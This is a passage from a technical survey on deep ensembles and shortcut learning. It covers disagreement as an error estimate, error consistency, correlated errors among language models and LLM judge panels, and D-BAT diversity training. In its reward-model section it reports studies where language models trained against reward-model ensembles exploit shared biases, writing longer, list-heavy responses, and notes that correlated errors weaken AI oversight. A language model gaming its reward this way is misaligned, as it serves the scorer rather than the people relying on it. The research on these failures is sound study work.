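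A network trained on these images quickly learns one feature for each label. That feature classifies 90% of the training examples, which then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, as in gradient starvation. The network memorises the remaining 10% from their noise, so its accuracy is 100% on the training images and 90% on new ones. Its starting weights determine which of the two features it learns, and each is equally likely. Members therefore fail on different images, and an ensemble with enough members covers all the features. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for a small convolutional network and many labels. If a share $\mu$ of images shows only one feature clearly, a single network's error is between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$, and the ensemble's is at most $0.01\mu$.

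The seed has this much influence because of the shape of the network's activation function, which for small inputs grows as the fourth power. The weight on a feature then grows in proportion to the cube of its current value, so a small head start soon becomes a large lead. For features that each occupy one patch of the image, a feature of strength $s$ with starting weight $w$ takes a time proportional to $1/(s^4 w^2)$ to learn. The first feature therefore wins if

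$$s_1^2\,w_1 > s_2^2\,w_2 .$$

If one feature is 10% stronger, the other can still be learned first if its starting weight is 21% larger. If one is twice as strong, the other needs a starting weight four times as large. Only the largest of many random starting weights matters, and it varies little between seeds, so a fourfold difference should be rare. Allen-Zhu and Li allow one feature to be consistently stronger and still find that the seed can reverse the order of learning, but they keep the strengths within a constant factor of each other. A shortcut that is far easier to learn than the intended feature falls outside this range.

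If each member independently learns the intended feature with probability $p$, then all $M$ members miss it with probability $(1-p)^M$. With five members, this probability is 3% when $p$ is 0.5 and 77% when $p$ is 0.05. Even with twenty members, it is still 36% when $p$ is 0.05.

The account also concerns features that are missing from some images, whereas a minority image contains a shortcut that points to the wrong label. Suppose an image shows only one of its label's two features. Half of the members learned that feature and respond to it at full strength. The others respond at most to the faint trace of the wrong label. In the units of the example, the average output is 0.5 for the right label and 0.05 for the wrong one, so the ensemble is right. On a minority image, the shortcut appears at full strength. If half of the members rely on it, the average output is 0.5 for each label. The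 members would then disagree a great deal, but averaging would not correct the error.

Some evidence suggests that real photographs have the structure the theory needs. Allen-Zhu and Li made heat maps of ten networks classifying cars and found that different networks relied on different parts of the car. They also trained new networks on the output of an intermediate layer of an existing one. When the new networks received only an eighth of that layer's channels, single-network accuracy in one set of runs fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, but ensemble accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. On artificial data drawn from bell curves, ensembling brought essentially no improvement, even though the seeds differed in the same way.

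### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

A second finding seems harder to reconcile with shared errors. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same network twice on the same data with different seeds and counted how often the two networks predicted different labels for new images. If each network is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the images, this disagreement rate could be anything from 0, when the errors are identical, to $2\varepsilon$, when they never overlap. It was close to $\varepsilon$. For networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection, the average test error was 33.7% and the disagreement rate was 30.7% when only the starting weights differed. When only the order of the examples differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. The disagreement rate therefore offers a way to estimate accuracy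 without labeling the new images.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated. With two labels, the argument is short. Imagine a very large number of runs, and group the images by the share $q$ of runs that predict the first label. The ensemble is calibrated if a fraction $q$ of the images in each group really have that label. Two randomly chosen runs then disagree on an image in the group with probability

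$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

A randomly chosen run is wrong with probability $1-q$ on the fraction $q$ of images that have the first label, and with probability $q$ on the rest, so its expected error rate is again $2q(1-q)$. A calibrated ensemble's predictions vary in the same proportions as the true labels, so two runs disagree with each other as often, on average, as one run disagrees with the true labels.

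The equality applies to averages over a whole test set. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier work found many images with more disagreement than error and many with more error than disagreement, and that these differences cancelled out. The disagreement rate can therefore predict overall accuracy well but be badly wrong for a particular group of images.

Shared minority errors violate the calibration condition directly. Suppose a certain share of runs follows the background on every minority image and gives the wrong one of two labels, while the rest follow the bird:

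| Share of runs following the background | Error on minority images | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Runs disagree just as much when a tenth of them are wrong as when nine tenths are, and only labels could distinguish the two cases. They don't disagree at all when every run is wrong.

This failure can be hard to detect on data like the training data. If every run on Waterbirds used only the background, the runs would never disagree, and using disagreement to estimate error would give a figure only five percentage points too low on new images drawn in the training proportions, but 100 points too low on minority images. In Waterbirds-CC, where bird and background are completely correlated, error and disagreement would both be zero on data like the training data, so the ensemble would be perfectly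 calibrated on that data but wrong on every minority image.

Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on PACS, which contains pictures of the same seven kinds of object in four styles. The estimate often stayed accurate when the style changed. Pretrained networks further trained on art had an error of 38.7% on sketches and a disagreement rate of 36.4%. But when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, the error was 67.2% and the disagreement rate only 21.0%. The two networks agreed on 79% of the cartoons but can both have been right on at most about 33%, so they must have given the same wrong label on at least 46%. Nobody planted a shortcut in PACS, and the shared errors may have other causes. Still, they show that different seeds can produce substantial disagreement on familiar data and very little on unfamiliar data.

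Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. To trust the estimate on new data, an engineer must first check that the ensemble is calibrated there. That check requires labels, and with labels the engineer could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think calibration is a reasonable assumption on data like the training data. Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using new images from that dataset and a broader dataset with the same classes. Calibration worsened as disagreement rose in both tests, and was worse overall on the broader dataset. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. The relationship therefore seems to hold more widely than the calibration theorem can explain, although these experiments did not isolate groups of images with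 a misleading shortcut.

### Missing cues and misleading cues

The result that seems to contradict shared shortcut errors most directly comes from Wimmer and colleagues, who trained ensembles on digits with a colour shortcut and found near-maximal disagreement, but its meaning depends on the test images. The networks learned to sort digits into three classes: 1 to 3, coloured red; 4 to 6, coloured green; and 7 to 9, coloured blue. The test images were zeros in their original black and white, so they contained neither a digit nor a colour that the networks had learned to classify, and none of the three labels was right.

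To weaken the shortcut, Wimmer and colleagues left some training images uncoloured rather than giving digits another class's colour. None of their tests included a digit with the wrong colour. The experiments therefore measure what members do when the shortcut is missing, and contain no minority images in the sense used for Waterbirds.

When every training image was coloured, the three members usually confidently predicted different classes for the same zero. Results varied much more for ensembles trained without colour, from agreement to conflict, and the members disagreed completely on few images. Wimmer and colleagues say the conflict covers most or nearly all of the zeros, but their charts show only the least confident 20% of predictions, so the pattern is clearest for that fifth. Ensembles of five gave similar results. The effect was weaker when the shortcut was a single coloured pixel,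 and when every training image had that pixel, the members began to agree again later in training.

They also tested black-and-white images of the digits from 1 to 9. Networks trained without colour were 97% accurate, while those trained with colour in every image were 41% accurate. Guessing would give 33%, so the second group had evidently learned little about shape. Disagreement was generally lower than on the zeros, but it remained high among the networks trained with colour in every image, again in their least confident predictions.

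One interpretation, which Wimmer and colleagues did not test, reconciles these results with shared shortcut errors. A network that relies on colour has learned how to respond to red, green and blue, but its training does not determine its answer when the colour is missing, so small differences between seeds can lead members to different answers. If an image contains a familiar colour that points to the wrong class, all members should make the same mistake because they have learned the same response to that colour. For example, they would confidently group a red four with the digits from 1 to 3.

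Hidayat's (2026) bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, comes closer to testing it. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on small photographs. In training, each digit had its own set of background photographs, so the background alone identified the label. Hidayat varied the size of this set from 1 to 64. A larger set makes the shortcut harder to learn because the network has to recognise more photographs. One test paired the familiar backgrounds with the wrong digits, and another used new backgrounds.

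The table gives the main results for a small network of about 62,000 weights. The cross-entropy figures follow from the differences Hidayat reports between the two losses.

| Training loss | Backgrounds per digit | Test backgrounds | One network | Eight members | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 | familiar, wrong digit | 37.5% | 42.1% | +4.6 |
| Squared error | 4 | new | 45.7% | 67.6% | +21.9 |
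| Squared error | 8 | familiar, wrong digit | 71.3% | 88.4% | +17.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 8 | familiar, wrong digit | 38.2% | 37.3% | −0.9 |

The results with four backgrounds per digit fit the reading well. A single network did 8 points better on new backgrounds than on misleading ones, but an ensemble of eight did 25.5 points better. Averaging corrected many more errors when the cue was unfamiliar, as expected if members made different mistakes there and similar ones when the cue was familiar. Hidayat suggests a similar explanation but warns that the two tests are not directly comparable, because new backgrounds also change the kind of image the network sees. The support is also indirect, because the thesis reported the accuracy of the averaged prediction but not how often members agreed in each test.

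When backgrounds were misleading, ensembling helped most with eight backgrounds per digit, where it raised accuracy by 17.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8). Most of that gain came from adding the second member. The ensemble chose the label indicated by the background 16.3% of the time, compared with 26.9% for a single network. With one or two backgrounds per digit, the networks followed the background almost every time and ensembling did not help. With 32 or more, single networks were already above 91% accuracy, which left little to gain. Seeds therefore made the most difference where a network was about as likely to rely on the shortcut as on the digit, as the multi-view account predicts.

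The choice of loss had a larger effect than ensembling. At eight backgrounds per digit, replacing squared error with cross-entropy lowered a single network's score by 33 points and removed the benefit of ensembling. With cross-entropy, ensembling raised the score by at most 5.3 points at any number of backgrounds. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers, so the headline gain of 17.1 points probably overstates what an ordinary deep ensemble would achieve. A larger network followed the background much more often and scored 13.0% at eight backgrounds per digit. Adding a second member never clearly improved on that network.

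### Which groups gain from ensembling

If ensembling helps only where members make different mistakes, some groups of examples should gain more than others. Two studies confirm this but seem to disagree about which groups gain more. Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) found in *FAIR-Ensemble* that the worst-off groups gained most. An ensemble of twenty networks raised accuracy from 49.7% to 59.1% on the ten CIFAR-100 classes where a single network did worst, and from 92.0% to 94.2% on the ten where it did best. Choosing classes because one network did badly on them may exaggerate the first gain slightly, since some of that network's errors would have been bad luck.

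In the same experiment, two members predicted different labels for 39.9% of images in the worst classes and 7.8% in the best. A single network's error rates on those classes were 50.3% and 8.0%. Disagreement was close to the error rate in the best classes, as Jiang and colleagues would predict, but about ten points below it in the worst. The greater disagreement in the worst classes gave averaging more room to reduce error, but the members also shared more errors there, which averaging could not remove.

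Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, found that ensembling often favoured groups that were already better off. They trained ensembles of ten networks on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, and compared groups defined by age, gender or race. In one task, classifying people as young or old, ensembling raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points, but the gap between how often the networks predicted the positive label for men and for women also widened by 2.2 points. The networks identified a larger share of the positive cases among men, but the same share among women. In some tasks the gaps did not change, and in a few they narrowed.

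Ko and colleagues mostly measured how much accuracy improved for classes chosen for their low or high accuracy. Schweighofer and colleagues instead compared groups of people within the same task, and measured whether the gap between their rates of positive predictions or true positives grew. Women could gain accuracy through fewer false positives while the gap in true positive rates widened, so an ensemble can improve every group's accuracy and still be less equal by the second study's measures.

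Both studies attribute their results to how much members differ within each group. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this with pairs of clothing photographs, which the networks had to classify as T-shirts or shirts. Each input in one group contained the same photograph twice, while each input in the other contained two different photographs with the same label. Members could rely on either photograph in the second group, so their predictions varied more and the group gained noticeably from ensembling. The first group did not gain noticeably, because the repeated photograph gave members no additional feature to learn.

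The CelebA experiment by Ko and colleagues is the closest of these to a shortcut problem, since most blond people in the training photographs are women. A single network classified only 9.4% of blond men correctly. An ensemble of twenty raised this to 21.8%, but still misclassified most of them.

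## Whether different architectures and training data make errors independent

The simplest way to get ensemble members to rely on different features is to combine networks with different architectures or training data, instead of varying only the random seed. This requires no special loss, but it helps only if the networks make different mistakes.

### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models will usually both be right, and two poor ones will often both be wrong, even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure called error consistency, a form of Cohen's kappa. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected share is

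$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

It is 1 when the models fail on exactly the same inputs and 0 when their errors overlap only as much as chance would produce. Suppose two networks each classify 80 of 100 images correctly:

| | Network B right | Network B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network A right | 72 | 8 |
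| Network A wrong | 8 | 12 |

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.84 and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68, so $\kappa$ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. If the errors were independent, the networks would both be wrong on 4 images instead of 12. Two networks with 95% accuracy and independent errors would have a higher $c_{\text{obs}}$, about 0.91, but a $\kappa$ of 0.

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image networks trained on photographs from ImageNet. On line drawings, the most similar pair had a $\kappa$ of 0.79, although one network had 18 layers and the other had 121, connected in a different pattern. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard network and one with feedback connections modelled on the brain had a $\kappa$ of 0.71, while pairs of people averaged 0.33. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture, which would explain why such different designs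 failed on the same images.

Error consistency treats two different wrong labels as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that this overstates similarity when there are more than two labels. Their alternative, CAPA, replaces $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the probability that two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from its own predicted probabilities, and adjusts the chance term to match.

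### Image classifiers trained in different ways

The best-known evidence for mixing training data comes from *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, in which Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 ImageNet classifiers. They paired a standard network with others that differed in random seed, training settings, architecture, training objective or dataset. For each pair, they measured how often exactly one of the two models was right, which is $1 - c_{\text{obs}}$. For most of the analysis, they used only models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so differences in accuracy could not explain the results.

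The errors overlapped less at each step of that list, from a different seed to a different dataset. Averaging the outputs of the standard network (76.5% accurate) and ALIGN (75.5%), which was trained to match web images with their captions, gave 83.4% accuracy. Adding a much weaker model, a version of CLIP with 63.3% accuracy that was also trained on captioned images, still raised a standard network from 76.2% to 77.7%. CLIP did better on man-made objects and the standard network did better on nature, and each tended to be more confident where it alone was right.

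These results favor varying the data over varying the architecture, but they do not isolate the effect of data. The pairs of models whose errors overlapped least usually differed in both dataset and objective, and only two models differed in objective alone. The tests also used ordinary ImageNet photographs, without a deliberately misleading shortcut.

Mixing architectures can raise accuracy, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found, but in later work it did not make ensembles unusually robust on unfamiliar images. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) grouped existing models by accuracy and built ensembles of four models with different architectures from each group. On new photographs and artificially corrupted ones, these ensembles did about as well as single models that matched their accuracy on familiar images.

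Abe and colleagues also studied uncertainty in ensembles whose members differed only in random seed. Members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but only because each member was less certain about them. When members were equally uncertain about familiar and unfamiliar images, they disagreed almost equally on both. A confident shortcut error would therefore produce little disagreement, even on an unfamiliar image.

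In Waterbirds-CC, a new architecture can only change whether the bird or the background is easier to learn. Training data from elsewhere could show which one defines the label, but only if that data breaks the link between birds and backgrounds, and photographs from the web also tend to show ducks on ponds.

### Reward models

Shared errors matter more when another system searches for them. A reward model scores a language model's responses by how likely people are to prefer them, and developers train the language model to earn high scores. This training pushes the language model towards any kind of response the reward model overrates.

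Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles prevent this. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned (further trained) each one five times on the same human preferences, with different seeds, to produce five reward models. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on data like the training data. They differed on new responses, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. In two of the three tasks, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses among the same sixteen candidates more than half the time.

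Ensembles of five reward models worked best when the members came from different pretraining runs. The researchers used each ensemble to choose the best of several candidate summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summary with an ordinary one. The larger model scored the chosen summary higher 90% of the time when the members differed in pretraining seed, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 85.3% when the researchers used a single reward model instead of an ensemble.

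Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. Language models trained against them wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied more from the source. Length was a shortcut feature, because preferred summaries in the human preference data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but every member rewarded length far beyond the range seen there. Lists rose to about half of assistant responses, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members used alone. Lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data, so that bias did not come from a simple correlation there. When the task rewarded factual accuracy, all members favoured short summaries with few numbers, and varying the pretraining seed made little difference.

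*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this result with a proof that adding reward models to an ensemble removes their independent errors but that the ensemble converges on any bias they share.

### Language models from different developers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, even though models from different companies differ in architecture, data and training methods all at once. The paper used two large sets of multiple-choice results. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set, compared with 33% for random choices, and 42% of the time in the other, compared with 13% for random choices.

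Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. In the first set, having the same developer raised the rate of matching wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with accuracy among 130 models, even though they compared each model only with those of other developers. Their preliminary analysis suggested that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, might not be enough to make errors more varied.

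*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) found the same problem in more recent models. It tested fifteen models on 305 four-option legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models averaged 74.6% accuracy, so if their errors had been independent, more than half of them would have been right on about 98% of the questions.

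At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if all fifteen had guessed at random, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' view that the group collectively "knows" the answers.

Correlation also limits what developers gain from using language models as a panel of judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If $n$ judges all have pairwise correlation $\rho$, they are worth

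$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges, which here is about 3.5. At the same correlation, no number of extra judges could raise this above 4.8. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of a nine-model panel at about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best judge.

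Lower correlation does not always mean fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging whether claims were true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

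One study used simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

According to the formula, a less accurate model can cancel the benefit of lower correlation. If both models accept 20% of false claims, the same drop in correlation reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other family instead accepts 26%, that share returns to 9.8%. Accuracy matters even more for a minority group. If two models each misclassify 90% of its images, both are wrong on 81% of them even when their errors are independent.

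*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found in experiments that panels of different models could still be more accurate than repeated answers from one model of similar accuracy. But agreement among the repeated answers sometimes better predicted whether the answer was right, so the panel that improves accuracy most may not give the best estimate of uncertainty.

### Shared shortcuts and hard questions

Models can fail on the same inputs because they follow the same shortcut or because those inputs are hard for any model. Suppose a test set is split in half. Two models are each right on 90% of the first half and 20% of the second, and their errors are independent within each half. Error consistency over the whole set is 0.49, almost the same as in the earlier example. This value would be the same whether the halves were easy and hard questions or majority and minority images.

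In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice results used by Kim and colleagues with a statistical model that gives every question its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation between language models disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had judged difficulty unimportant because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. But they were asking the narrower question of whether difficulty explains why similarity rises with capability, rather than whether it explains the correlation as a whole.

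The reanalysis estimates difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so it does not prove that the models err independently. Jo and colleagues showed this problem using simple classifiers that predict people's incomes. When they analysed only random forests, which combine many decision trees, the forests' errors looked unrelated. Adding other kinds of classifier revealed that the forests shared errors. Similarly, if every network in a study of Waterbirds followed the background, the minority images would simply look difficult. Jo and colleagues also proved that if difficulty can vary freely between questions and models, it can explain any pattern of right and wrong answers without shared errors.

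*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, but these figures are weak evidence of a shared bias. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so their errors would correlate even if their forecasts were unrelated. For example, if half of the events happen and two forecasters give unrelated probabilities with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

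Matching wrong answers are better evidence, because difficulty alone does not explain why models choose the same wrong option. But a faulty question or answer key can explain it. Of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark, two depended on a document the models had not received, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. In two others, the right answer was "both" or "none", and the models tended to pick a specific option instead, which resembles a shortcut.

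In *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), experts who built a bioengineering benchmark reviewed the 40 multiple-choice questions with the highest or lowest model accuracy and flagged 21 for revision or removal. As models improve, faulty questions probably account for a growing share of their remaining "errors", which could explain part of the trend that Kim and colleagues found. But faulty questions do not explain every case. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports strongly correlated errors among small models estimating quantities, and removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers barely changed the average error.

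Changing a suspected cue while leaving the question the same is a more direct test. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) did this by rotating the answer options in a multiple-choice test given to 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors followed the answer letters rather than the questions' content, so it came from a preference for certain letters. But this pattern depended mainly on one small model, so it cannot explain why so many models share errors. Shah and colleagues' shuffling experiments applied the same approach to images. The approach works only when researchers already know which cue to change.

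## D-BAT: training each new member to contradict the earlier ones

Changing the random seed, architecture or training data can make ensemble members differ, but the training loss doesn't reward them for it. D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), developed by Pagliardini and colleagues, adds that reward. It trains members one after another. Each new member has to fit the same labels as the earlier ones while contradicting them on unlabelled inputs unlike the training data, called disagreement data.

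An older way to make a new member different is to give extra weight to the training examples that earlier members misclassified. This works only if the earlier members made training errors. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* points out that in MNIST-CIFAR, a network that uses only the digit makes none, so there is nothing to reweight. Images in which the digit and the photograph conflict have to come from outside the training set, and they can be unlabelled.

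### Bounding an error without labels

Suppose an engineer has trained a network $h_1$ on Waterbirds-CC and has unlabelled photographs from the place where people will use it. Without labels, the engineer cannot count the network's errors there, but can count how often it and another network give different answers. Let $e(h_1)$ be the share of the new photographs that $h_1$ misclassifies, $d(h_1, h)$ the share on which $h_1$ and $h$ give different labels, and $F$ the set of models that fit the training data as well as possible. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some model $h^*$ in $F$ is also right about the new data. Then

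$$e(h_1) = d(h_1, h^*) \le \max_{h \in F} d(h_1, h).$$

The equality holds because $h^*$ gives the true labels, so disagreeing with it is the same as being wrong. The inequality holds because $h^*$ is one of the models in $F$, even if nobody knows which one. If every model that fits the training data agrees with $h_1$ on the new photographs, $h_1$ must be right about them.

The assumption holds in Waterbirds-CC but fails in Arjovsky and colleagues' Colored-MNIST, where the deliberately wrong labels keep the correct classifier out of $F$.

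Even when the assumption holds, the bound can be useless. A large network can fit every training label and still contradict $h_1$ on every new photograph, which puts the maximum disagreement at 100%. If $h_1$ uses only the background and half of the new photographs are minority images, its true error is 50%. The bound is also hard to compute, because nobody can search the whole of $F$. Training finds one model that disagrees with $h_1$ a lot, but another model in $F$ may disagree more, so the measured disagreement could be smaller than the error it is meant to bound.

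Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, made a similar bound informative by restricting the rival to a linear model. They kept the classifier fixed and trained the linear model on its outputs to agree with the classifier on the original data and disagree with it on the new data. The bound is the sum of the classifier's error on the original data, the increase in disagreement from the original data to the new data, and a small allowance for sampling. It is valid if the classifier's disagreement with the true labels increases by no more than its disagreement with the linear model.

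Across eleven image collections, this bound held in 98.9% of cases for classifiers trained in most of the usual ways, and it differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. Four other estimates were closer, at 7 to 11 points, but underestimated the error in at least 70% of cases. For classifiers trained to hide the differences between the two datasets, the bound held only 75% of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because hiding those differences also makes it harder for a rival classifier to disagree on one dataset alone. None of the collections had a shortcut planted to correlate completely with the label, so the results do not show that the bound would hold in Waterbirds-CC.

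D-BAT uses the bound mainly to justify training a second model that fits the same labels as $h_1$ but disagrees with it as much as possible on new inputs. If $h_1$ relies on a shortcut, the second model may rely on the intended feature. Keeping both models also spreads the ensemble over more of $F$, which changing only the random seed fails to do.

### The training procedure

The first member trains in the ordinary way, on the labels alone. Its weights then stay fixed while a second network, $h_2$, trains from its own random starting weights. At each step, the algorithm draws a labelled example $(x, y)$ from the training data and an unlabelled input $\tilde{x}$ from the disagreement data, and adjusts the weights of $h_2$ to reduce

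$$\ell(h_2(x), y) + \alpha\, A(\tilde{x}),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $A$ is a penalty for agreeing with $h_1$, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's weight.

For two labels, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two networks give to the first label on $\tilde{x}$. The penalty is

$$A(\tilde{x}) = -\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big).$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of getting two different labels if each network picked one at random according to its own probabilities. The penalty is therefore low when the networks are likely to contradict each other:

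| First network's probability | Second says 0.95 | Second says 0.5 | Second says 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.35 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 1.14 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the first network gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95, the second can reduce its penalty from 2.35 to 0.69 by becoming undecided, or to 0.10 by confidently predicting "waterbird". With the confident "waterbird" prediction, the pair's disagreement, measured by the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, is 0.71 bits. The penalty has no effect where the first network is undecided (last row). It acts most strongly where the first network is confident, as it usually is when it makes a shortcut error.

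In larger ensembles, each new member's penalty is the average of its penalties against all earlier members. With two labels, this penalty can encourage a new confident answer from the third member only on inputs where the first two agree. Where they disagree, it pushes the third member's probabilities towards 0.5. Suppose the first two members give "landbird" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for a photograph. A third member that matches either probability has an average penalty of 1.23, while one that gives 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69, the lowest possible.

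Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training all the members at once, but found it unstable. On a simple problem with points on a plane, sequential training gave one model with a straight boundary and another with a slightly more complicated one. Simultaneous training gave two more complicated models and lost the simplest solution. They wanted to keep that solution because nobody knows in advance whether the easy feature is a shortcut. However, sequential training prevents the members from training in parallel. For the three datasets of natural images, the search for good settings and the training took about two weeks on one processor.

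On the same simple problem, D-BAT did not need separate disagreement data, because such data could be made by moving training points slightly in whichever direction most reduced agreement between the models. This does not work for photographs, because changes too small to see can alter a deep network's answer. A second network could then disagree with the first on the altered images without having learned a different feature.

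### More than two labels

With more than two labels, two networks can disagree in many ways. Pagliardini and colleagues reduce the problem to two labels by taking the label to which one network gives the highest probability and grouping all the others together as "not that label". They report that this worked well with either network's top label. Their algorithm for whole ensembles uses the new member's top label, because it then groups the labels only once for each input.

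Rosenfeld and Garg criticise this extension because a low penalty no longer guarantees different predictions. Suppose there are 65 labels and the first network is certain that an image shows a chair. If the second network gives "chair" a probability of 2% and every other label about 1.5%, both predict "chair", yet the penalty is only 0.02. With two labels, the penalty for agreeing would be at least 0.69. In their experiments, D-BAT's penalty produced less disagreement than one they designed to replace it.

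Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that perfectly minimising that replacement can still fail to maximise disagreement when there are more than two labels. They proposed $-\log(1-p)$ instead, where $p$ is the new model's probability for the label it should avoid, and proved that minimising this loss does maximise disagreement, given unlimited data and an unrestricted model. It produced more disagreement than Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80% of 130 comparisons.

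Marchant and colleagues note that D-BAT's loss has no such guarantee. But when the first network is certain of its answer and its top label defines the grouping, D-BAT's penalty is exactly $-\log(1-p)$. The chair example gives the same low value under both losses, but further training would keep reducing $p$ until the prediction changed. The dispute therefore matters less for D-BAT than it first seems to, and it barely matters for the experiments with two labels, where all of these losses reward confident contradiction. It also concerns only how much two models disagree, and a loss that maximises disagreement more reliably need not lead to the intended feature.

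### Why the second model changes features

Pagliardini and colleagues proved, for a very small example, that the second model uses the feature the first model ignores. Every input has a colour and a shape, each either 0 or 1. In the training data, colour, shape and label are always equal, and the first model predicts the label from colour alone. The disagreement data contain the two combinations missing from the training data, in equal numbers. Under these conditions, the second model predicts the label from shape alone (Theorem 3.1).

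The proof amounts to filling in four cells:

| Colour | Shape | Where the combination appears | First model's answer | What determines the second model's answer | Second model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | training data | 0 | the label, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | training data | 1 | the label, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | disagreement data | 1 | the penalty | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | disagreement data | 0 | the penalty | 1 |

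The second model's answers match the shape in every row, even though it never receives a label for an input whose colour and shape conflict. The labels determine its answers on the familiar combinations, and the penalty makes it reverse the first model's answers on the others. Because there are only two features, the resulting answers must match the shape.

The theorem needs disagreement data in which the features appear in new combinations, such as waterbirds on land. The proof also assumes that these data contain none of the familiar combinations. If they include ducks on ponds, which a background classifier gets right, the penalty pushes the second model towards the wrong answer on them. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that D-BAT's accuracy depends heavily on the spurious ratio of the disagreement data,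 which is the share of examples where the shortcut gives the correct label.

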